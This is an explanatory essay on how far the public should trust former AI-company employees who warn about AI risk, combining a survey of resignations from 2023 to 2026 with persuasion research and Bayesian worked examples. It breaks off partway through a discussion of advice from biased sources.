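# Trust in former insiders who warn about AI risks

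## Who the former insiders are, and the terms needed to judge them

Since 2023, a growing number of people have left the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems and then warned the public about the technology. Most of them worked at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, at Anthropic, or at Google and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. Some warn about how a company may use what its users tell it in confidence. Others warn that people may lose control of machines smarter than they are, and several think such machines could kill everyone. They are all former insiders, meaning people who worked at an organisation and now speak publicly about it from outside.

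Critics who never worked at an AI company make many of the same claims but seem to get less attention. In May 2023, Associated Press' *'Godfather of AI' leaves Google, warns of tech's dangers* described sounding alarms about AI as "a popular pastime" taken up by Elon Musk, Noam Chomsky and Henry Kissinger, but reported that insiders' concerns were "attracting particular attention". That attention doesn't show that people believe the insiders. In September 2026, one Anthropic researcher's resignation posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), but the number of views doesn't show how many readers believed them. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, reported that public interest in AI risk surged in the following days. The heads of AI companies were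 calling for a slowdown in the same week, however, so the surge cannot be attributed to the resignation alone.

Most people are inclined to trust a former insider who speaks against a former opinion, a former employer or a personal interest, because such a person seems to have less reason than most to mislead. But these are three separate grounds for trust, and an audience may credit a speaker with all three when only one applies.

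### The warnings, 2023 to 2026

The best known of these departures is that of Geoffrey Hinton, who did much of the early research on neural networks, the programs, loosely modelled on brain cells, from which present AI systems descend. On 1 May 2023 Hinton, then 75, announced in a post that he had left Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google". DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reports that he had come to expect machines smarter than people much sooner than he once had. A New York Times reporter had implied that he left in order to criticise Google. Hinton corrected this in the post and added, "Google has acted very responsibly." Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* (2023) reproduces the post.

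On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven worked or had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, according to Time. Hinton and two other senior computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, endorsed it. The signatories wrote that AI companies hold substantial non-public information about what their systems can and cannot do, how adequate their protective measures are, and how large the different risks are. They said the companies had only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments, and none to share it with civil society. "Broad confidentiality agreements" kept employees from voicing their concerns to anyone except the companies themselves. Ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient, they argued, because these focus on illegal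 activity, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

The signatories asked the companies for four commitments. A company would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk, or punish critics by interfering with money they had already earned. It would give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns about risk to its board, to regulators and to an independent expert body. It would let them raise these concerns openly, including with the public, as long as they protected trade secrets. It would not retaliate against anyone who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. In return, the signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous channel existed, staff should try it before going to the public.

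The letter describes the kinds of things that companies know and the public does not, but it reveals no undisclosed fact about any system. That is consistent with the signatories' complaint, but it gave readers little to check. Of the five signatories who still worked at an AI company, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave a name. Of the eight who had left, six did, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's restrictive exit agreement. Thirteen people are too few to prove much, but this is the pattern one would expect if current staff feared retaliation.

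Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), resigned in October 2024 and wrote that neither OpenAI, nor any other leading laboratory, nor the world was ready for AGI. OpenAI defines AGI as a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* reported that two researchers resigned within days of each other in February 2026. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI and published an essay opposing an advertising business built on the intimate things people tell ChatGPT. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote in a published farewell letter that "the world is in peril."

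Some insiders warned without leaving their companies. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within a day or so, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

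On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in posts that reached 100 million people. On 11 September Joe Benton explained why he had left the same company in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026). Josh Engels announced on 12 September that he had left Google DeepMind's AGI safety team, and on 14 September his former colleague Bilal Chughtai wrote that AI "has the potential to kill us all" (quoted in Wu, *AI may 'kill us all', says Google DeepMind researcher in exit post*, 2026). At the start of October David Robinson, who had led the work on OpenAI's published safety reports, resigned with an essay in The Atlantic (Bloomberg, *OpenAI safety employee quits, urges nuclear-level safeguards for AI risks*, 2026). The same weekend Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, published his own warning (444, *Felmondott az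 OpenAI egyik biztonsági vezetője*, 2026).

These departures were partly a chain reaction, though more of announcements than of decisions to leave. Benton had left Anthropic two weeks before he explained why, and wrote that Coxon's resignation made him want to say more right away. Engels had left DeepMind three weeks before his post. Both had by then chosen to join METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. People had also left AI companies in alarm before. KSL's *'Gambling with our lives'*, by CNN reporters, points out that Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, was founded by OpenAI employees who were worried about that company's approach to safety.

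### Taking a speaker's word

Philosophers use the word *testimony* for any case of learning something from another person's word, whether that person is a witness in court or a passer-by giving directions. Outsiders depend on testimony for most of what they know about the inside of an AI company, because they cannot repeat the company's tests and may never hear the results. *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (Rai, 2026) reports Benton's argument that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. If the 2024 signatories were right about confidentiality agreements, the public will often hear a former insider's conclusion without the evidence for it, and will have to judge the conclusion largely by judging the person.

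*Source credibility* is how far an audience thinks a speaker knows the truth and will tell it. Knowing the truth is *expertise* and being willing to tell it is *trustworthiness*, and a speaker can have one without the other. The head of an AI company plainly has expertise. But when AI companies speak of a threat to humanity, sceptics see part of a push to make their products seem all-powerful, as the Associated Press reported in September 2026, which means they doubt the companies' trustworthiness. An honest friend who has read two articles about AI is trustworthy but has little expertise. A former insider appears to have both, with expertise from the job and trustworthiness from having given it up, and this is a large part of the appeal.

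Credibility in this sense is the audience's opinion of a speaker, and it can be higher or lower than the speaker deserves. It also varies with the subject. An engineer who spent three years testing models knows a lot about how thoroughly the company tests them, but that experience teaches much less about whether superhuman machines will exist in 2035. A listener who rightly believes the engineer about the testing may trust the forecast just as much without noticing.

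The term *counter-attitudinal* is also confusing, because persuasion researchers use it in two senses. In many of their experiments it describes a message that the audience disagrees with, such as a speech for higher taxes played to people who want lower ones. Elsewhere it describes a message that goes against the speaker's own views, such as a speech for higher taxes from a well-known opponent of taxation. For a listener who already feared AI, Hinton's 2023 warning was counter-attitudinal only in the second sense. When a lifelong critic of AI addresses enthusiastic engineers, the message is counter-attitudinal only in the first sense, because the audience disagrees with it but expects it from that speaker.

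An experiment on disagreeable messages may therefore not apply to former insiders at all. Their case depends on the relation between message and speaker, so *counter-attitudinal speech* here means speech against the position that the audience believes the speaker holds or used to hold. The audience may be mistaken, and a speaker who has said the same thing for twenty years can still surprise people who had assumed otherwise. A *convert* is someone who actually once held the opposite view and says so.

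### Changing one's mind, paying a price, leaving a job

Reporters who write about these departures tend to group unlike cases together. NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?* lists Jan Leike near Sharma among researchers who walked away. Leike accused his employer when he left OpenAI in 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sharma did write of pressures to set aside what matters most, but he later explained in *Why I Left Anthropic* that he had just wanted to say goodbye and had not expected his letter to spread. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) uses the word "whistleblower" for Coxon, who had told the Axios reporter that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors.

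A change of belief, a statement against interest and a break with an employer are three different things. In a *change of belief*, the speaker used to think one thing and now thinks another. A *statement against interest*, a phrase from the law of evidence, is a statement that would harm the speaker's finances, standing or legal position, whatever the speaker believed before. A *break with an employer* happens when the speaker stops working there, on good terms or bad. Any of the three can occur without the others, as the career of an invented employee will show. Her name is Marta, and she tests models for safety at an AI company.

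Suppose first that Marta joined the company thinking that machines smarter than people were forty years away. After two years of testing, she thinks they are five years away, and she says so on the company's own podcast. Her chief executive has been telling investors the same thing for months, and she keeps her job, her shares and her friends. Marta has only changed her mind. If the test results changed it, her new opinion indirectly reflects evidence that the listener cannot see. But she may instead have picked up the view from colleagues who all hold it, so it is useful to ask her what she saw. The podcast did not test her candour, because it was easy to say there what her chief executive was already saying.

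Now suppose that Marta always thought it was five years, and took the job because of it. While still employed there, she tells a parliamentary committee that the company released a model before her team had finished testing it. She hasn't changed her mind or left her employer, but she has made a statement against interest, because her shares may fall and she has lost her chance of promotion. A listener may infer that she probably means it, since people seldom harm their own interests to say something they think is false, unless someone is paying them enough to make up for it. Her sincerity is strong evidence about the unfinished tests, because she saw them herself. It doesn't support her five-year forecast, which she already held when she was hired and could sincerely believe but be wrong about.

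Or suppose that Marta sells her shares at a good price and moves to a research charity on a similar salary. Her old chief executive thanks her in public. The next week she repeats in an interview what she has been saying since before she was hired. She has left her employer without changing her mind or losing money. A listener may infer that she prefers the new job and can now speak without asking the press office. If she said she left because of the company's conduct, the listener would also learn that one person who knew the company well thought badly enough of it to leave. That is evidence about how the company is run, but not about whether machines will escape human control.

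The same sorting works on real cases, though less neatly. Brundage's departure comes close to Marta's move to the charity. He added that he didn't think his verdict on readiness was controversial among OpenAI's leaders, and the company offered to support his later work, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*. The writer nevertheless found it "hard not to think" that the timing had something to do with OpenAI's plans to become a for-profit company. That may be true, but the suspicion was the writer's, and readers who took it for Brundage's own testimony would have attributed to him a quarrel he had not announced. Engels wrote that he "now" thinks there is "a terrifying chance" of immense harm within five years, according to The Indian Express' *'We need more time'* (2026). The "now" suggests that his belief changed, but he was already working on a safety team, and nobody can say how much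 it changed without knowing what he thought when he joined.

Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher still at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon that AI could kill all humans. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) says the episode was new because key staff still at the company endorsed such a view. Hubinger's view on extinction hardly contradicted his employer, whose spokesperson replied that Anthropic had always been open about unprecedented risks. But he also wrote that the company, despite its good intentions, had no plan for avoiding a superintelligence beyond human control. If any part of his post was a statement against interest, it was this claim, which no press office would have volunteered.

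People disagree even about whether a warning serves the speaker's interest. The day after Coxon's post, Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants a pause in AI development, said that "the very people building this technology admit" its danger. People admit only what they would rather not say, so Sanders was treating the warning as a statement against interest. Sceptics who hear the same words as a sales pitch think the warning serves the builders' interest. They and Sanders can agree on what the builders said and how much the builders know, and still draw opposite conclusions, because they disagree about what the builders stood to gain. Judging a former insider therefore involves establishing whether the speaker has changed a belief, spoken against an interest or broken with an employer, and concluding only what that supports.

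## Why a speaker who takes an unexpected position seems trustworthy

When Senator Sanders said that the builders of AI "admit" its danger, he gave their words extra weight because they seemed to speak against their own interests. Psychologists have tested this inference in the laboratory since the 1960s. In the 1970s Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken, drawing on Harold Kelley's work, built a theory around it called the attribution account of persuasion. Attribution here means explaining why people do what they do. On this account, listeners consider, perhaps only half consciously, why a speaker is making a claim. If the best explanation they find is that the claim is true, they tend to believe it.

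### From expectation to belief

In 1978 the three published an experiment about a large company that is polluting the river of a small town in the American West. The company can overhaul its waste disposal at once and risk financial trouble, or make gradual changes and risk ruining the river for good. A lawyer running for mayor gives a speech in favour of the overhaul. Should the speech persuade anyone?

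The inference starts before the lawyer speaks, when listeners use what they know about him to predict his position. They expect him to side with the company if he used to represent industry, and to favor protecting the river if he used to represent environmental groups.

If he were the environmentalists' lawyer, listeners would expect such a speech and could explain it by his role, without reference to the state of the river. When one cause would be enough to produce a statement, people rely less on the other possible causes, including the facts. Kelley called this *discounting*. The overhaul may still be the right policy, but the speech gives listeners little reason to think so.

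Now suppose he was a lawyer for industry. His background cannot explain the speech, because it pushed the other way. Listeners infer that whatever overcame it must have been especially strong, which Kelley called *augmentation*. They conclude that the evidence about the river convinced him, so they see him as unbiased and move towards his opinion.

Wood (1978) pointed out in *Generality of the Causal Inference Mediation of Opinion Change* that this inference assumes a response to the facts is the only plausible reason for speaking out of character. That is a strong assumption, since the lawyer may have quarrelled with his old clients, want a reputation for independence, or own a hotel on the river. Listeners who think of no other motive will credit the facts by default, so the inference comes most easily to someone who knows only one thing about the speaker, such as a reader who knows only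 that an AI researcher left a well-paid job. Even if evidence did convince the researcher, that evidence may have been poor. How much the surprise should move a listener is a question of probability, separate from how much it does.

Eagly, Wood and Chaiken distinguished two suspicions an audience may have about a speaker. A *knowledge bias* is the audience's belief that a speaker's background has distorted what they think is true. A lawyer for environmentalists, for example, may be honest but have spent ten years reading one side's reports. A *reporting bias* is the audience's belief that a speaker is unwilling to say what they think is true. A candidate addressing a company's workers has an obvious reason to go easy on the company, whatever he believes. Both terms describe the audience's opinion, so an unbiased speaker can still be suspected of either.

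Resigning from an AI company removes the most obvious source of reporting bias, since a former employee no longer has a chief executive to please. Hinton gave a version of this as his reason for leaving Google. But resigning does not remove knowledge bias. A researcher who spent five years on a safety team, among colleagues who all expected disaster, still has that background after leaving. Listeners who notice only the resignation may think the speaker is unbiased in general, although it addresses only one of the two biases.

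The distinction between a biased source and an untrustworthy one has held up well. Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) argued for dividing credibility into expertise, bias and the judge's point of view. In *When Sources Honestly Provide Their Biased Opinion*, Wallace, Wegener and Petty (2020) objected that earlier researchers had confused bias with untrustworthiness, and treated the two as separate perceptions that affect persuasion independently. In a marketing paper, *Consuming Information from Sources Perceived as Biased versus Untrustworthy* (2020), they made the same point about shoppers, who may doubt a seller because they think the seller is lying or because they think the seller is sincere but biased.

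### What the early experiments found

In the best-known early test, Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966) presented a convicted mobster and a prosecuting attorney who argued for either more or less power for law enforcement officials. *The Effect of Disconfirmation and Discrepancy on Attitude Change* (Nemecek, 1985) reports that each speaker seemed more credible, and changed more opinions, when he argued against his own interest. For the prosecutor that meant asking for less power, and for the criminal it meant asking for more. Since they gained from opposite messages, better arguments on one side cannot explain both gains. When both asked for more power, the criminal was more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant.

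Until then, researchers had mostly treated credibility as something a speaker already had, such as a title or a reputation. The criminal had no reputation for honesty, so he was believable because he took a position people didn't expect from a criminal.

Koeske and Crano (1968), in *The effect of congruous and incongruous source-statement combinations upon the judged credibility*, compared speakers who made likely and unlikely statements, and included a speaker about whom readers had no expectation. According to Wood's summary, speakers who said the expected thing were slightly less credible than this neutral speaker but just as persuasive. Part of the apparent bonus for surprising speakers may therefore be a penalty for predictable ones, and that penalty may reduce the speaker's credibility without making the claim less persuasive. Wood lists the experiment among those in which the predicted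 effects did not reliably appear. She suspected that readers had not always held the expectations that the researchers wanted them to hold, and few of the early researchers had asked readers what they expected.

Eagly, Wood and Chaiken designed the 1978 experiment to separate the two biases. All the students read the same pro-environment speech, so the arguments could not account for any difference between groups. The researchers had described the dispute in a way that left students neutral at the start. The groups differed only in what they were told about the candidate. Some learnt about his past ties to industry or to environmental groups. Others learnt whether his audience was company workers or a mixture of environmentalists and businesspeople who lived off tourism, and some learnt both.

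The speech persuaded students more when it went against their expectations, whether those came from the candidate's past or from his audience. Students who expected a pro-environment speech because of his past thought he was sincere but had a skewed view of the issue. Students who expected one because he was talking to environmentalists thought he was insincere as well, since he might have been saying only what his audience wanted to hear.

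One finding did not fit the theory, whose central step is that listeners credit the facts for a speaker's unexpected position. The researchers asked students how important the "facts" had been in shaping the candidate's position, and those who had encountered the surprising candidate answered no differently from the rest. Wood attributed this to the wording, because her own later study asked about "factual evidence" and found the difference she had predicted. She may well be right, but it is not reassuring that support for the theory's central step would then depend on how the question is worded.

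For that study, her master's thesis, Wood had 288 female students read two interviews with an invented student called Jim H. In the first, Jim argued strongly for or against unlimited freedom of speech. In the second, an interviewer asked him whether the university should restrict pornography on campus, and he always took the side that the reader opposed. A third of the readers learnt nothing about his views on free speech. Another 79 students never saw his answer on pornography and estimated how likely he was to take a given position on it. On a 15-point scale, they gave about 12 to a position that matched his views on free speech and about 4 to one that clashed with them. These estimates confirmed that Jim's views on free speech led students to expect a particular position on pornography.

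Readers found Jim less biased and more objective when he broke their expectation, and they thought evidence had played a larger part in his view. They found him equally sincere in every version, as one would expect if they doubted his judgement and not his honesty. The effect on their own opinions was much weaker. The difference across the three groups was marginal and passed the usual statistical threshold only under a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in the predicted direction alone. In direct comparisons, readers of the surprising Jim moved further than readers of the predictable one, but neither group differed reliably from readers who knew nothing about him. (One sentence in Wood's results reverses the direction, apparently by mistake, since her discussion of the same figures gives it as it is here.) Wood noticed that the effect was largest on how readers explained Jim's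 position, smaller on how biased he seemed, and smallest on their own opinions. People may therefore be quite sure that a former insider is unbiased and still hardly change their minds about AI.

### Surprise as a reason to look harder

If listeners are persuaded by their trust in a speaker, they have little reason to check the arguments. Wood's readers did recall fewer of Jim's arguments when he had surprised them than when they knew nothing about him. Priester and Petty (1995), in *Source Attributions and Persuasion*, tested this more directly. Researchers measure scrutiny by giving some readers strong arguments for a proposal and others weak ones. The strong arguments persuade far better if readers are thinking about them, but the two sets do about equally well if they aren't. Priester and Petty found that a speaker who took an unexpected position seemed more trustworthy and got less scrutiny.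 This held mainly for people who don't much enjoy thinking, as measured by a questionnaire called the need for cognition scale. People who do enjoy it examined the arguments whoever was speaking.

In *Individual Versus Group Interest Violation*, Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2001) thought it odd that listeners examine a speaker's arguments less closely when his position is unexpected, because elsewhere in psychology surprise makes people think harder. People expect most others to agree with them, for example, and they read an argument more carefully after learning that most others disagree. Petty and colleagues proposed that earlier researchers had always studied unexpected positions that also harmed the speaker. A criminal who asks for stronger law enforcement is saying something unexpected, but he is also harming himself, so listeners conclude that he must be honest. Without that explanation,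 they would have to examine his arguments to resolve their surprise.

To separate surprise from trust, Petty and colleagues studied speakers who argue against the interest of their own group. Someone who gives up a personal advantage looks generous, but someone who argues against their own group may look fair-minded or disloyal, and observers can't easily tell which. Arguing against one's group should therefore surprise people without gaining their trust.

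In the first experiment, 66 students at Ohio State University read the opening of a letter by "Bill Johnston" about who should get a scholarship. In one version a single student would receive it, and Johnston argued either for himself or for another finalist. On a scale from −3 to +3, readers rated his trustworthiness at 0.83 when he argued for himself and 1.86 when he argued for the other finalist. Asked why he wrote the letter, 39 per cent of those who saw him argue for the other finalist mentioned selflessness. In another version the scholarships would go to a whole group. Johnston, whom the researchers described as Black and whose parents had not attended the university, argued either for minority students or for the children of alumni. Readers were much more surprised when he argued for the children of alumni, but they did not trust him more. They rated his trustworthiness at 0.87, against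 1.36 when he argued for minority students, although the difference was not statistically significant.

About sixteen people read each letter, so finding no difference proves little. Petty and colleagues repeated the group version with 48 more people and two kinds of writer, one Black with no alumni parents and one White with alumni parents. Readers rated the surprising and predictable writers almost equally trustworthy, at 1.42 and 1.38, so the lack of a difference looks solid enough.

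In the second experiment, which was about scrutiny, another 288 students read an article proposing free tuition for one group in return for work for the university. The writer belonged either to that group or to a different one. Some articles gave strong arguments, such as that the savings would let the university hire outstanding professors, and others gave weak ones, such as that the savings would pay for paint and shrubbery. The table shows the readers' average opinion of the proposal, as reported by Petty and colleagues, from 1 (strongly opposed) to 9 (strongly in favour).

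| Readers | Arguments | Writer backs own group (expected) | Writer backs another group (unexpected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Strong | 5.04 | 5.94 |
| All | Weak | 4.83 | 4.65 |
| High need for cognition | Strong | 5.08 | 5.80 |
| High need for cognition | Weak | 4.32 | 4.84 |
| Low need for cognition | Strong | 5.00 | 6.07 |
| Low need for cognition | Weak | 5.35 | 4.45 |

Strong arguments beat weak ones by 1.29 points when the writer took the unexpected side, but the quality of the arguments made no reliable difference when the writer took the expected side. Surprise had made readers more attentive, as Petty and colleagues predicted.

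Across all readers, surprise barely hurt the weak article, which scored 4.65 from the surprising writer and 4.83 from the predictable one. Nearly all the effect of surprise was on the strong article, which scored 0.90 higher from the surprising writer. The weak article did clearly worse only among readers with a low need for cognition, who rated it 0.90 lower when the writer was surprising. These readers would otherwise not have bothered to judge the arguments, and once surprise made them do it, they noticed that the arguments were bad. Readers who enjoy thinking liked the weak article slightly better from the surprising writer. Each subgroup had only thirty to forty people, so the exact sizes of these differences are unreliable.

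An unexpected position may not make every speaker more persuasive. Taking the unexpected side won the Black writer more agreement overall (5.62 against 4.75), but it did not do so for the White writer (4.96 against 5.13). Petty and colleagues had not predicted this difference. They suggest that the students, who were all White, paid more attention to the Black writer's position. The increase in scrutiny, however, did not depend on which writer the students had read.

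### Where the two accounts disagree

The attribution account and the surprise account predict different responses to weak arguments. If an unexpected position mainly makes listeners trust the speaker, they stop checking the arguments, and a weak case persuades them nearly as well as a strong one. If it mainly puzzles them, they check more carefully, and a weak case becomes less persuasive. Petty and colleagues thought that both can happen. In their view, listeners check less when a speaker gives up something personal, because trust outweighs surprise, and more when a speaker merely departs from the group, because they are surprised but have no added reason to trust the speaker.

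This is a sensible way to fit the findings together, but its two halves come from different experiments. Petty and colleagues acknowledged that they had not compared how much scrutiny the two kinds of speaker receive in a single study. They also had not measured surprise and scrutiny in the same readers, so they inferred the link between the two.

Jim H. is also hard to classify. He gave up nothing by supporting restrictions on pornography, and if surprise alone makes people look harder, Wood's readers should have attended more closely to what he said. But they recalled fewer of his arguments. Recall is a poor measure of scrutiny, since a reader can weigh an argument properly and then forget it. Still, the result suggests that personal sacrifice is not essential, and that a flattering explanation for the surprise may be enough. In Jim's case, the explanation was that the evidence had persuaded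 him against his inclinations. This is compatible with the view of Petty and colleagues, who allow that scrutiny can also fall when people simply take the message to be valid.

How much the audience cares about the subject also seems to matter a good deal. Eagly and Chaiken found in 1975 that people recalled the most arguments from the speaker who broke their expectation, contrary to Wood's later result. Wood thought the results conflicted because Eagly and Chaiken had used topics that students had reason to care about, the spread of venereal disease and the job market facing graduates. *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980) supports that explanation. Students who expected a later discussion of the topic changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, and the speaker's likability made no difference to them. Students who expected to discuss something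 else relied on the speaker. People who think AI may take their job are probably more like the first group, so a former insider's standing may matter less to them than to people scrolling past.

Neither account implies that surprise is persuasive by itself, and Nemecek's own experiment is some evidence that it isn't. He ran it at a religious college that required students to attend chapel twice a week. Of the 183 students who took part, a control group read no message, and the others read a short statement recommending a certain number of services. The supposed speaker was a spokesman for the Moral Majority (a conservative Christian movement), a long-serving member of the faculty, a student representative, or a known opponent of organised religion. Nemecek separately varied how far the recommendation was from what students expected of the speaker and how far it was from their own preference.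 He expected surprise to be the main influence on students' opinions, but it accounted for less than 2 per cent of the variation in them, and for almost nothing once he allowed for the distance from their own preference.

That does less damage to the attribution account than it seems to, because in the four most surprising versions the speaker always wanted more chapel than students expected. The Moral Majority spokesman, for instance, asked for six services a week when students expected about four, but his known leanings still explained the request. Only the opponent of religion, and perhaps the student representative, argued against their expected leanings. On the attribution account, a speaker gains trust by going against the suspected bias and should gain none by going further in its direction. An AI safety researcher who has always been worried, and who resigns with a more alarming forecast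 than anyone expected, is in the same position as the Moral Majority spokesman.

A position may also be so unexpected that it becomes less persuasive. Nemecek describes a 1976 study in which Wood and Eagly showed people statements about the Watergate scandal. The most unexpected statements persuaded somewhat less than the moderately unexpected ones, and Wood and Eagly suggested that readers doubted the speaker had really said or meant them.

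A former insider who criticises an AI company usually goes against both personal interest and the group. If Petty and colleagues are right, listeners who mainly notice the lost salary and shares should trust the speaker and ask few questions, while those who mainly notice that the speaker has turned on former colleagues should be surprised, unsure of the motive, and keener to examine the case. Ziegler, Diehl and Ruther (2002) argued along similar lines in *Multiple Source Characteristics and Persuasion* that an unexpected combination of traits in one speaker calls for closer reading, and some people may find it unexpected that a company expert opposes the company. People who look closely will want evidence, but confidentiality often leaves the insider with little to show them. A warning with few checkable details may therefore persuade trusting listeners but fare badly with curious ones.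 These predictions extrapolate from research on scholarships and tuition breaks, and none of these researchers tested them on anything like a resignation from an AI company.

### What the designs leave out

Nearly all the evidence in these experiments comes from American undergraduates, who were all women in Wood's case and all White in both of Petty and colleagues' main experiments. The researchers had good reasons for these choices, such as needing readers with no stake in a minority scholarship. But a fifty-year-old engineer who has heard many resignation speeches may well explain them differently than a student would. Petty and colleagues noted that people in some cultures expect others to act against self-interest, and a speaker who did so there would gain nothing by it.

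Most of the speakers in these experiments were fictional, and readers knew only what the experimenter told them. This makes the theory's first step, forming an expectation about what the speaker will say, artificially easy. A student who has just read that Jim H. is for unlimited free speech has one clear expectation. Someone who reads about Joe Benton's departure from Anthropic might expect loyalty, because he worked for an AI company, or alarm, because he worked on its safety team. The same warning would contradict the first expectation and confirm the second. Jim and the mayoral candidate also didn't announce a change of mind, as a convert does. Researchers have studied such announcements separately.

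Each experiment also used one or two messages. If the pollution speech happened to suit a candidate from industry particularly well, repeating the experiment with more students would not reveal this, but repeating it with twenty different speeches might. The effect on trust does recur across subjects as different as law enforcement, pollution and scholarships, which is somewhat reassuring. The effect on opinion is smaller and less consistent.

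Most of the researchers measured opinions within minutes of the reading, but the effect of a speaker's credibility can fade. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, found that readers discounted material from an untrustworthy source at first, but became less sceptical over time as they separated the content from the source. *The Effects of Source Credibility*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many experiments) by Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, found that the effect of a credible source decays quickly. A former insider's advantage over a lifelong critic may therefore be largest on the day of the resignation and much smaller some weeks later. Arguments seem to have a more lasting effect, since in Chaiken's experiments, changes of opinion based on the content of a message outlasted those based on the speaker.

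## How much a warning against expectation should count as evidence

The experiments on mobsters and scholarships do not settle whether listeners give too much weight to a speaker who argues against expectation, because most of the speakers were invented and there was no fact about whether they were right. Anyone willing to guess a few numbers can still calculate how much a listener should change their mind.

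### The arithmetic of a warning

A *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a smoke alarm sounds on 90 per cent of nights when there is a fire and on 1 per cent of nights when there isn't. Its likelihood ratio is 90, so the alarm is strong evidence of a fire. If smoke from making toast sets it off on half of the nights without a fire, the ratio falls below 2, and the alarm is much weaker evidence even though it still detects 90 per cent of fires.

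Suppose a listener, before hearing from anyone, gives a probability of 0.3 to the claim that an AI company's safety practice is seriously inadequate. The odds are then 0.3 to 0.7, or about 0.43 to 1. To revise them in light of evidence, the listener uses Bayes' theorem and multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio to get the new odds.

Suppose a listener starts with a probability of 0.3 that the practice is inadequate. Suppose also that a loyal employee, who has always defended the company, would warn the public with probability 0.02 if the practice is inadequate, since most loyal people keep quiet or complain internally, and 0.002 if it is adequate. The warning is 10 times as likely if the practice is inadequate, so the listener should raise the probability to 0.81. A standing critic, who has campaigned against the company for years, would warn with probability 0.9 if the practice is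 inadequate and 0.6 if it is adequate. The critic's warning is only 1.5 times as likely if the practice is inadequate, so it should raise the probability only to 0.39.

Suppose 1,000 companies each have one loyal employee and one critic, and safety practice is inadequate at 300 of the companies. About six loyal employees speak out at those 300, and one or two speak out at the other 700, so about four in five of their warnings are right. The critics issue 690 warnings, of which 270 are right, covering all but 30 of the bad companies. Someone who wants to hear about every bad company should therefore listen to the critics, even though a single warning from a loyal employee is better evidence.

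This calculation does not imply that the critic is less honest than the employee. The critic's warning is weak evidence because the critic would probably have given it even if practice were adequate, and an audience that concludes from it that the critic is untrustworthy has made a mistake. The same predictability would make the critic's approval valuable as evidence. If the critic chose not to warn, the probability of inadequate practice would fall from 0.3 to about 0.10.

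The strength of a warning as evidence depends on how much more likely it is if the company's safety work is poor than if it is sound, not on rarity alone. Suppose these probabilities are 0.02 and 0.002, a ratio of 10. Suppose also that loyal employees sometimes fall out with a manager and take revenge in public, whatever the state of the safety work, and that this adds 0.008 to both probabilities. Such a warning is still very unusual, but the ratio drops to 2.8.

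| Speaker | Probability of warning if practice is inadequate | Probability of warning if practice is adequate | Likelihood ratio | Listener's probability after the warning (0.30 before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal employee | 0.02 | 0.002 | 10 | 0.81 |
| Standing critic | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.39 |
| Loyal employee who may bear a grudge | 0.028 | 0.010 | 2.8 | 0.55 |

The difference between 0.81 and 0.55 in the table is the error Wood warned of, attributing a warning to the facts because no other motive comes to mind. A listener who makes this error may be right that the warning is surprising, but has overlooked another improbable explanation, such as a grudge. Even a small chance of a grudge matters, because a loyal employee at a well-run company was so unlikely to give an unprompted warning.

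All these numbers are invented, and for real companies the second probability is especially hard to estimate, because nobody has a list of adequately run AI companies and how many loyal employees denounced each one. The example also assumes that the listener is right about the speaker's past loyalty, and that the speaker is one particular employee rather than whichever of several thousand happened to come forward. Still, it shows why people disagree about defectors. Those who are impressed think such a warning would hardly ever come from a well-run company, while others can think of several ways it might.

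### Advice that goes against a bias

In 1985 the political scientist Randall Calvert used the same reasoning to explain why a sensible person might seek advice from someone biased. The decision maker in his model cares only about choosing well, not about hearing agreeable things. The advice is imperfect because the adviser reduces a complicated matter to a simple recommendation. Calvert showed that under some conditions the decision maker should prefer a source that shares their own leaning. Psychologists call preferring such sources selective exposure, and people often attribute it to closed minds.

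Suppose a president thinks a planned military operation has a 0.85 probability of being sound and will go ahead if that probability is above 0.5. A neutral adviser correctly judges 80% of sound operations and 80% of unsound ones. If this adviser opposes the plan, the probability that it is sound falls to 0.59, and the president goes ahead anyway. Consulting the adviser was a waste of time, because neither answer could have changed the decision.

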